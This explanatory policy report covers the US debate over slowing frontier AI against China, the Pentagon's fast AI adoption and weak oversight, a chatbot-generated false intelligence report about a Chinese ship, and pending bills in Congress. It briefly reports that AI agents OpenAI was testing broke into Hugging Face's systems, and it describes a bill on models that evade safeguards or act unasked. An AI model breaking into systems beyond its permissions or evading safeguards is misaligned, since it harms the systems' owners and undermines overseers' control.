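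A developer that trains its models on the answers of American models can learn only what those models can do. If American companies release better models later, the developer has to wait for the new answers or discover the methods itself. For this reason, *America First*, a newsletter post from August, argues that pacing American AI would very plausibly also slow open models in the rest of the world. The post relies on one researcher's rough estimate of how much of Kimi K3 came from American models, and expresses doubt about how confident the researcher would be in that estimate.

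The effect might also come late, because a company eight months behind would still have eight months of existing American models to distill after the slowdown began. But distillers seem to value the newest model. MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

### What six months at half speed would cost

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is the gap that would remain if the United States slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into those it develops at home, with its own chips, talent and data, and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggling, espionage and other routes. Simple arithmetic shows why the division matters.

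If American companies are 8 months ahead and work at half speed for 6 months, they make 3 months of normal progress. Chinese companies working at full speed make 6, so the American lead shrinks from 8 months to 5.

Now suppose that half of China's progress comes from learning from American models, and that this half slows down in step with them. China's pace falls to three quarters. Its companies make 4.5 months of progress, the lead falls by 1.5 months, and 6.5 remain. In general,

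lead lost = *D* × (1 − *d*),

where *D* is the progress that American companies forgo, in months, and *d* is the share of Chinese progress that depends on them. In the example *D* is 3 and *d* is one half.

The table applies the formula to longer slowdowns, again with invented figures and an initial lead of 8 months.

| American slowdown | Lead left if China keeps its full pace | Lead left if half of China's progress depends on US models |
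|---|---|---|
| 6 months at half speed | 5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months' complete pause | 2 months | 5 months |
| 2 years at half speed | China leads by 4 months | 2 months |

Two years at half speed would give safety researchers the extra year that Amodei wants. On these figures, the United States would stay ahead only if China depends heavily on American models. With an initial lead of 4 months, every result is 4 months worse. The United States would still be narrowly ahead after six months at half speed, but after two years it would have lost the lead in either column.

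American companies could also limit distillation. If they stopped it completely in this example, China would keep only the half of its progress that it makes at home, so the United States could slow to half speed without losing any of its lead. Real distillers would get around some of the barriers, but the example shows why Amodei's proposals on security belong with his proposals on pace.

This calculation assumes that a month of progress is worth the same at any time, but self-improving AI could change that. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once models reach a certain level. A country that reaches that level 8 months before its rival does 16 months' worth of research before the rival gets there. With a 5-month lead, it does only 10 months' worth. The 3-month slowdown therefore loses it 6 months' worth of research, and the loss keeps growing if each advance speeds up the next.

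Even a short slowdown could therefore be harmful to the United States, but if Coxon and Amodei are right about the danger, the months just before that stage are also when extra time for safety work would be most useful. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, the United States would immediately lose its lead in models, however fast its companies had been working.

### What Beijing has said about slowing down

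The arithmetic assumes that China would not choose to slow down, and nothing its government said in September suggests that it would. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer attributed this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy, and they doubted that the reaction was a permanent position.

Chinese officials do talk about the dangers of AI. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that AI could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security. He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find weaknesses in software and turn them into weapons. Most of these dangers come from how hostile people might use AI, so they give the Chinese government little reason to slow its own development.

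China's top leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also for control of the risks and a global framework for governing AI. Such a framework could in principle include limits on pace, but they have not offered any. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers afraid that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). That fear could lead Beijing to seek limits on both sides or to speed up its own development, and a country whose nuclear deterrent seems to be at risk may well do both.

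### The missile gap and the case against it

Vagle compares the fear of a Chinese victory to the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union. American analysts had projected hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles, partly from what Soviet factories might be able to build, but in 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful in place.

The comparison with the missile gap works best for chips and money, where China is far behind and anyone forecasting Chinese dominance has to assume a great deal of future production. It works less well for the models, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it, whereas American officials could not count Soviet missiles until they had satellite photographs. Tests show that China is a real competitor whose models have stayed within about a year of the frontier for most of the time since 2023. People who believed in the missile gap were also wrong about who was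 ahead, while almost everybody now agrees that the United States leads in AI and the argument is about how quickly it could lose that lead.

China does not have to build the best model to be a threat, and that is a better argument than the one Vagle attacks. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and the dispute over xAI's gas turbines near Memphis suggests that it is hard to find in the United States. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best at applying AI, and describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying close behind in models while it catches up in chips.

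On this view, better models are the United States' main advantage, and they have to make up for China's strength in almost everything that comes after them. If both countries had equally good models, the one with more factories and more power would win. A slowdown would therefore hurt the United States even if it stayed 5 months ahead, because its lead has to be large enough to offset China's other advantages.

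This is a good argument against a long slowdown, and against any slowdown without tight export controls, but it is less persuasive against a short one. China will have its robots and power stations whether or not American companies pause, and an economy that takes years to build factories around AI will gain little from getting a model three months sooner. If the contest depends on manufacturing, the United States would also gain more from building factories and power stations than from saving a few months of model development.

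### From better models to a stronger military

Elbaum, who wants the Pentagon to protect its head start, says a military advantage requires access to frontier models. The armed forces also have to integrate, test and deploy the models.

A country may not need the best frontier models to lead in some military uses of AI. Although its military is behind overall, China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms, according to a Taiwan-based analyst cited in Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). A small drone cannot carry the computers that a frontier model needs, so a swarm depends more on cheap hardware, specialised software and practice.

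China's targeting networks also improved while American models were ahead. These networks combine data from satellites, aircraft and ships so that missiles can hit distant targets. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told a defence forum in early December that China had added AI to them in the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds presented this as a warning, and it is one. But China made this progress while American laboratories were working at full speed, so it is poor evidence that their speed protects the American military lead.

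In cyber operations, a few months' lead in models matters much more. The British and American tests found that the best American models had abilities Kimi K3 lacked entirely, and an attacker can use a newly discovered software flaw the same day. A slowdown would let China's hackers match American tools sooner, leaving American defenders less time to use those tools to find and repair flaws first.

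The time that armed forces take to adopt a model can matter more than a lead in developing it. Suppose American companies are 8 months ahead, the Pentagon takes 12 months to adopt a new model and China's military takes 3. American forces would have the model after 12 months, and Chinese forces would have an equivalent one after 11. If the Pentagon cut its delay by three months, it would gain as much time as American companies would lose by working at half speed for six months.

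## How fast the Pentagon is adopting AI, and what checks it has

The Pentagon has been trying to adopt AI faster since 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth signed an order to make the whole department an "AI-first" force. Stanley and Meink argued against a slowdown eight months later, in September.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth announced the order, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), in a speech on 12 January, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. By "AI-first" he meant that each office should redesign its methods as if today's AI had existed when they were first designed, rather than just add AI to existing work.

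Most of the orders came with a deadline.

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Services, combatant commands and agencies each name at least three projects to follow the seven priority projects | 8 February 2026 |
| Services and agencies submit plans for hiring AI staff | 10 March |
| The CDAO sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 9 April |
| Contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause | 8 July |
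| Military users demonstrate first results from the seven projects | 9 July |
| Offices that refuse the CDAO data explain why | Within 7 days of the refusal |
| The newest commercial models reach military users | Within 30 days of public release |

The last order is the most closely connected to the slowdown debate. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models months or years old, and he made quick delivery a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The "any lawful use" clause is the condition Anthropic refused in February.

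Hegseth also told his staff to weigh risk "as if we were at war" and to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either danger or define alignment, which could mean that a model does what people intend or merely that the department's offices agree. If he meant the first, he was asserting the premise Stanley's argument most depends on, that racing is less dangerous than falling behind.

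The Pentagon also favors adoption in its budgets. It decides which AI tools to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and what they contribute to missions, and officials review the budgets of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Commanders can therefore put funding at risk by holding back a tool that seems unreliable, but may see no harm from adopting it too early until it fails.

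The department had used "Responsible AI" to mean making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Hegseth kept the term, but under it he required models to be free of ideological "tuning" that distorts their answers and free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. Neither requirement deals with ordinary errors, such as confusing one kind of cargo with another.

### Counting GenAI.mil's users

GenAI.mil has clearly grown very fast, but officials and reporters have counted its users in different ways. The starting figure of 80,000 comes from remarks Michael made in June at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. The Next Web treats it as the platform's own user count at its launch in December. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reports it as the number of AI users in December, which may include people who used other tools. Later figures come from Stanley's May testimony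 to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), and from Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department, perhaps on any tool (DefenseScoop) |
| 14 May 2026 | More than 1.2 million | Users, with no period given (Stanley) |
| June | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day", in Michael's words (DefenseScoop) |
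| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Users recorded, with no period given (Kelley) |
| Late September | About 500,000 | "Power users", with no definition given (Harper) |
| Late September | More than 2 million | Users in a single week (Graham) |

When Michael said 1.5 million people used GenAI.mil "every day", he probably meant that 1.5 million had used it by then. If the July figure counts everyone who had ever used the platform, his statement would otherwise mean that about 88% of them logged in daily, including weekends. The September figure is the most informative because it covers a specific week. Michael put the department's workforce at 3.5 million, so well over half of it used GenAI.mil that week.

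The number of users does not measure how useful the platform was to them. Michael gave modest examples, saying that people write job descriptions with it and that a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. That is a large saving if the report is accurate, but it is one official's example, not a measured average. By June, staff had built more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks, up from the 60,000 that Stanley reported a month earlier.

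Training has lagged. In June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses and others were on a waiting list, or about one person trained or waiting for every 30 users. Michael said that the department had written clear policies and that using AI at work was "not that different" from using a web browser, where staff also have to follow rules about what they look up. The comparison works for misuse but less well for mistakes, because a browser shows a page that somebody else wrote, while a chatbot can make up an answer that has no source.

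The platform has not always met Hegseth's 30-day target. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there only on 31 August, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The version of Gemini that the Pentagon integrated in four days came from a supplier it had already approved, so updating a familiar product is evidently much quicker than admitting a new one.

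### How Maven finds and strikes targets

The Maven Smart System is used for war and is older than the chatbots. Project Maven began in 2017, when intelligence analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Its engineers trained computer-vision models to search the video and alert analysts to anything of interest. Stanley told Congress that good models were not enough, because analysts were still switching between eight unconnected screens. The team had engineers work alongside military users and built the software around how those users made decisions.

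Palantir's present system does three main jobs, according to Defense One (2026): it generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage afterwards. In practice the work goes roughly like this:

1. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data in one place.
2. Detection models mark objects in the images, such as vehicles or launchers, and draw analysts' attention to unusual activity.
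3. The software compares these objects with public information and with military databases to identify possible targets. A commander can ask for a list by type, for example radar stations.
4. It proposes weapons that suit each target.
5. Commanders decide what to strike, and forces carry out the attack.
6. The software compares new images with old ones to help judge whether the strike worked.

Requesting a list by type became easier in late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude was added to the system, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude there with other models.

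Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, was Maven's largest test. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. The number of users had quadrupled to over 50,000. He testified that the systems had cut targeting "from days into seconds", but on the next page he said they had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. The two claims may describe different stages of the work, but he did not define either one.

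His testimony is good evidence that the military relied heavily on Maven and that the software saved time. He gave no figures for wrong identifications or civilian deaths, and did not estimate how many of the 13,000 targets the military would have struck without Maven. Speed is a benefit only if targeting stays accurate, and an error rate of 1% across 13,000 strikes would mean 130 mistakes.

Michael, however, said in June that a sophisticated group of people still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helped choose when to strike, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Maven generating targets. He may have meant that people approve the final list after software suggests candidates. If so, the list depends on AI, because people seldom add targets they haven't been shown.

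### Where AI has helped and where it has not

Officers outside Stanley's office also report benefits. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August that AI-assisted intelligence lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). He also said enemies with simple AI tools were making it harder for commanders to know which digital information to believe. In May, he had been among the senior officers calling for caution in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

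*Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes two technology officials who compared AI's successes and failures at a forum in November. Paul Damchik, an adviser to the Army's intelligence staff, said that automatic target recognition had "really earned its place", because it takes over work that analysts needed days or months to learn. He said suppliers had repeatedly overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, in which AI draws the conclusions itself, and added that it "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman of the Air Force found AI valuable for personnel and logistics work and described it as a help to people, not a replacement for them.

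The difference makes sense because recognising a launcher in a photograph is a narrow task with a right answer, and engineers can score a model on thousands of examples. An analyst trying to work out what a ship is carrying, and why, has to judge incomplete and sometimes deceptive evidence, often with no way to check the answer in time.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an analyst tried something close to automated analysis, with alarming results. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle retold it in The Intercept ten days later, complaining that nobody seemed to care.

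An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to help prepare an intelligence report. The chatbot misidentified material on a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components for nuclear weapons. The report circulated across the military during the war with Iran, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials discovered the error and called off the operation, according to AFP's summary in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* adds that armed personnel had been planning to board and that aircraft were already in the air.

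In a less reliable retelling, the newsletter post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, Brittiney V (2026) says that the analyst used AI a second time to put the conclusion into the standard format of an intelligence report. If this is right, it would explain a lot, because officers trust reports in that format, which trained people have normally checked.

The AI gave a wrong answer. One person accepted it and sent it on, others planned an armed boarding without confirming it, and others finally checked it. People were involved at every step, which suggests that human involvement is not a sufficient safeguard.

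The account comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment, and nobody has published the report itself. Later articles repeat CNN's account without confirming it. Four people familiar with the event are still reasonable grounds for believing that there was a false report, a planned interception and a late cancellation. The claim that it "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear which chatbot the analyst used or whether it was on GenAI.mil.

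Intelligence agencies have made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. That precedent makes a war look less certain, though boarding a ship by force in wartime would have been considerably more dangerous. AI lets one person produce a convincing report more quickly, and it lets more people do so.

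### Rules on autonomous weapons and testing

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself if three senior officials approve it before development and again before the forces receive it. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three at the first stage. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

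Sean Parnell said during the Anthropic dispute that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. His statement describes an intention, since the directive would permit some such weapons. The directive is a department policy, not a law, so the department can change it, and Michael's barrier-removal team might be able to waive the directive's reviews.

The directive covers weapons but not cyber operations. Its main restrictions do not apply to software that recommends a target to a person or to a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report. The directive would not have applied in the case of the Chinese ship.

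Testing has similar gaps. Federal law requires large weapons programmes to pass realistic operational tests before full production, but this requirement does not cover a chatbot subscription. An independent Pentagon office oversees the weapons tests, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. ChatGPT went through months of security testing, which would show whether it was safe to run on a military network, but such tests are not designed to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer about a ship's cargo.

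That team has no authority over some requirements because Congress wrote them into law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper by Courtney, points out that programme managers have to meet the 30-day target for new models while complying with binding provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy.

### The responsible-AI office

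The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the department's broader safeguards in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October. It describes a system in which the CDAO writes the guidance for responsible AI and the services and agencies carry it out. The guidance was always meant partly to speed adoption, because the department assumed in its 2022 plan that soldiers would adopt AI faster if they had good reason to trust it.

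By February 2026 the CDAO had filled only three of the ten posts that a 2023 memo had authorised for this work, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). By April, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete. The council that brings the services together to solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance for generative AI. That lapse began before Hegseth took office, so his strategy cannot have caused it, but the strategy set new deployment deadlines while most of the posts were empty.

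Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department told GAO they ran into problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning from other services while it built its own oversight. The council has met again since August 2025, but it has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

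GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one use of AI each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. However, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that for four of the ten uses, respondents said no requirement matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, where mistakes may matter most. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so ten are far too few to support a conclusion about the rest, and GAO did not claim otherwise.

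The department replied by email that it agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. But CDAO officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. That reorganisation began in August 2025, when the CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, moved under Michael's office. The people who check the department's AI now work for an office that Hegseth measures by the speed of deployment, under an official whose job includes removing barriers to it. They may still do the work well, but three people cannot closely examine 378 uses, and their superiors have little incentive to hire more people who might slow deployment.

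### What a slowdown in frontier development would affect

Most of what the Pentagon does with AI today would continue if companies developed frontier models more slowly.

| Programme | What it depends on | Effect of slower frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models already on sale | Present uses continue; better models arrive later |
| Maven | Combined data and specialised detection models, with a language model added | Core functions continue; the language model improves more slowly |
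| Swarm Forge, the drone-swarm project | Cheap drones, specialised software and practice | Little |
| Agent Network and Enterprise Agents | General-purpose models that can complete long tasks reliably | Progress slows noticeably |
| AI Arsenal, a plan for military computing centres | Chips, electricity and buildings | Running models continues; training could slow if limits applied to the government too |

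The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion for AI Arsenal in the 2027 budget, according to DefenseScoop. Stanley told Congress that AI Arsenal's largest centres would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. The department would then be developing models as well as buying them, and this is the only plan in this section that a limit on frontier training could directly restrict. The smaller centres would adapt existing models to a region's dialects or equipment, or analyse drone video near the front. That work could continue under such a limit.

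The Pentagon could also keep the 30-day target if AI development slowed. The 30 days start when a company releases a model, so fewer releases would make the target easier to meet and give testers more time with each model.

Model quality matters most for agents, because small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. These rates are illustrative, but this effect is why an agent that plans a campaign may need a better model than the ones on GenAI.mil, while a clerk drafting a job description can manage with the current ones.

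## Criticism and legislation in Congress

Most members of Congress who called for action in September were talking about AI companies, and only a few criticised the Pentagon. Some of the bills before Congress concern the armed forces' use of AI and would not change the pace of development, while others concern development and would affect the Pentagon mainly through the models it buys.

### Blumenthal, Sanders and Jeffries

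Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made the most direct criticism. According to Népszava, he said that an AI that breaks into websites and damages systems threatens the Pentagon just as it does any other organisation. He also said the department can be very good at assessing risks but had so far avoided that responsibility. The newspaper paraphrased him in Hungarian, so the article is not a reliable source for his exact words. It also wrongly attributes Evan Hubinger's 10 percent estimate to Jacob Coxon.

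The substance does fit what Blumenthal wrote elsewhere. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which gave him a recent example of the danger. On 9 September he wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have limited an independent audit of the breach. The letter, which his office published in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight". Republicans were also worried, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries to the company.

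Stanley and Meink compared the United States with its rivals. Blumenthal pointed to a danger that could come from an American supplier's own model, and being ahead of China would not protect against that. But he asked the department to assess the risk, so an official could accept his whole criticism and still oppose a slowdown.

His charge that the department had avoided its responsibility has some support in the staff shortage Oliverio reported at its responsible-AI office. But that office deals with the military's use of AI in general, so the shortage is only indirect evidence of how well the Pentagon prepares for a model that escapes control.

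Bernie Sanders had argued for slower development long before September, partly because he expected AI to eliminate many jobs. That argument does not depend on AI escaping control, so Michael could not answer it by calling the extinction warnings exaggerated. It is weaker as a reason to slow frontier development, because employers can replace workers with existing models. Slower development would delay some job losses, but limiting adoption would address them more directly.

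Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for legislation to regulate AI on 13 September, saying that lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Népszava also counts him among the critics of the Pentagon's position, but there is little sign that he was answering the Pentagon. Meink's statement had not yet appeared when he made the call, and the example he gave the next day was a colleague's bill on commercial developers.

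Other Democrats had criticised how the department adopts AI, a concern that would apply even if frontier development stopped. On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote to Hegseth about agreements that let the military use eight companies' AI on classified systems. She wrote that the department had announced them with "virtually no details" of the contracts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes another letter, in which Democratic lawmakers worried that the department had put adoption ahead of governance and that faulty operations may have resulted.

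### Members who agreed with the Pentagon

House Speaker Mike Johnson came closest to Stanley's argument when he said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. At the same press conference, on 15 September, he said that AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

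Those two positions are hard to reconcile. If American companies slow down for six months, China gains the same amount of time whether the slowdown is voluntary or required by law. Johnson could reply that a voluntary slowdown is easier to reverse, because a company can speed up again as soon as a rival gets too close, while Congress might take months to repeal a law. That is a real advantage, but Congress could get much of it by writing an expiry date into the law.

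The other Republican leaders Roll Call quoted did not mention China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said that no proposal was ready for a vote and that the calendar was crowded. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wondered whether the parties could agree. John Thune, the majority leader, was writing an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina disagreed with President Trump that the warnings were a "hoax", but wanted the industry to draft its own rules before Congress put any of them into law.

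Democrats generally favoured heavier regulation than Republicans, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted the government to test models for loss of control, and he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Sanders spoke at the same Washington event as Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

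Concern about military AI crossed party lines. In May Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who chairs an Armed Services subcommittee, discussed the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems. The Pentagon proposed to raise it from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. The Cipher Brief quotes her warning that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its weapons directive "was not designed to contemplate". Her concern that the rules were falling behind the weapons was close to the Democrats' complaint, though she was not asking for a slowdown in frontier AI development.

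### How a bill could pass

Congress can change what the Pentagon may lawfully do, attach conditions to its funding, and make officials answer questions. Unlike the Pentagon, it can also regulate AI companies directly. All of this was difficult in autumn 2026. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November midterm elections as essentially gone by 16 September.

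The Senate can pass a bill without a formal vote if no senator objects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in September by objecting. One was presumably the bill of Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. He promised to keep trying, Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Because a single objection is enough, these defeats don't show how many senators opposed the bills. Otherwise, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then a majority in the House and the president's signature.

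Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. That gives the defence bill an advantage, since Congress passes one every year.

### The Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers

In October, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would use the Pentagon's buying power to get information from AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules, which would apply, with some further conditions, to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more.

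A covered company would have to tell the department who has access to its models' weights and how it protects them. It would report thefts, sabotage and unauthorised access, and any case in which a model had evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody asked for. Three deadlines would apply:

- The company would report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it.
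- It would report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem is material.
- At least every 90 days, it would certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

The two sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand, a Democrat, said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Banks, a Republican, stressed adversaries who steal American technology, and said the bill would help stop insider threats and preserve the country's AI advantage. In March, he had asked Hegseth to have a new Pentagon committee investigate what sabotage of frontier models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

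The bill would partly address Blumenthal's complaint by regularly giving the department the evidence it needs to assess the risk. The department would still have to read that evidence and act on it, and an understaffed office that receives hundreds of pages every 90 days may do little more than file them.

The seven-day deadline starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so it can keep studying an embarrassing behaviour before deciding that it is serious. A deadline that ran from the first observation would be harder to avoid but would produce more false alarms.

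It is also unclear how many suppliers the bill would cover. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier companies were worth up to $200 million each, but actual spending may be lower. It is hard for outsiders to tell which of the eight agreements of May 2026 would pass the threshold because of the secrecy Warren complained about. The bill would not cover a smaller company that sold the Pentagon a dangerous model for less than the threshold.

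The bill deals with suppliers' security and their models' behaviour. It would not have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship, because it does not cover how military staff use chatbots. It also does not limit what the military may do with a model or how fast companies develop new ones, so Stanley's objection to a slowdown does not apply to it. There was no sign of a vote by early December.

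### Safeguards in the 2027 defence bill

Members who cannot get a separate bill to a vote often try to add their proposal to the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many were meant to speed up adoption, while others required the department to write standards for its use of AI. One created the AI Futures Steering Committee, to which Banks addressed his questions about sabotage.

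In early March, soon after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Senate Democrats were considering legislation to set stronger limits on domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). By late April, Congress was still far from passing such legislation, and Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its model for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) points out that, without new laws, companies' limits on military use depend on contracts that may have loopholes.

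The Pentagon's agreements let it use a supplier's AI for anything lawful, so if Congress banned a use, the ban would apply to every supplier at once without anyone renegotiating a contract. The Federation of American Scientists considers the phrase "all lawful purposes" nebulous, according to Responsible Statecraft, and Congress could make it more precise.

Such a law would also answer the department's best argument against Anthropic. Michael and Hegseth objected to a private company deciding how the military operates, but Congress is elected and has the constitutional power to regulate the armed forces. A ban on the bulk analysis of Americans' data, for example, would meet both Anthropic's concern about surveillance and the Pentagon's concern about democratic authority, and an official who still objected would have to defend the surveillance itself.

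Congress could write the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons into law. Népszava reports, without naming a bill, that lawmakers wanted a new review procedure and wanted decisions by autonomous systems to be built around human judgement. Even a law that copied the Pentagon's directive word for word would be more binding than the directive, because the department could not change the law and Michael's barrier-removal team could not waive it.

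A law against drones choosing targets by themselves would reduce commanders' flexibility. If an enemy jammed the links between drones and their operators, commanders might want the restriction lifted within days, but Congress could take months to change the law. A provision could allow a temporary waiver and require the defence secretary to notify Congress quickly. Commanders would keep some flexibility, and members of Congress would at least learn how often commanders used the waiver.

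On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act. It wanted the department to protect safety and ethics and meet its legal obligations as it develops military AI. Such proposals are not binding until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law, which has happened in December in most recent years.

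President Trump could veto a bill if he disliked its limits, but a veto would also hold up everything else in it. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto.

### Bills on how companies develop AI

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table shows five proposals on AI development, of which only the last would stop it.

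| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirements | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Developers give the Energy Department information before deploying advanced AI; the department evaluates risks such as loss of control | Could delay releases |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk | Little |
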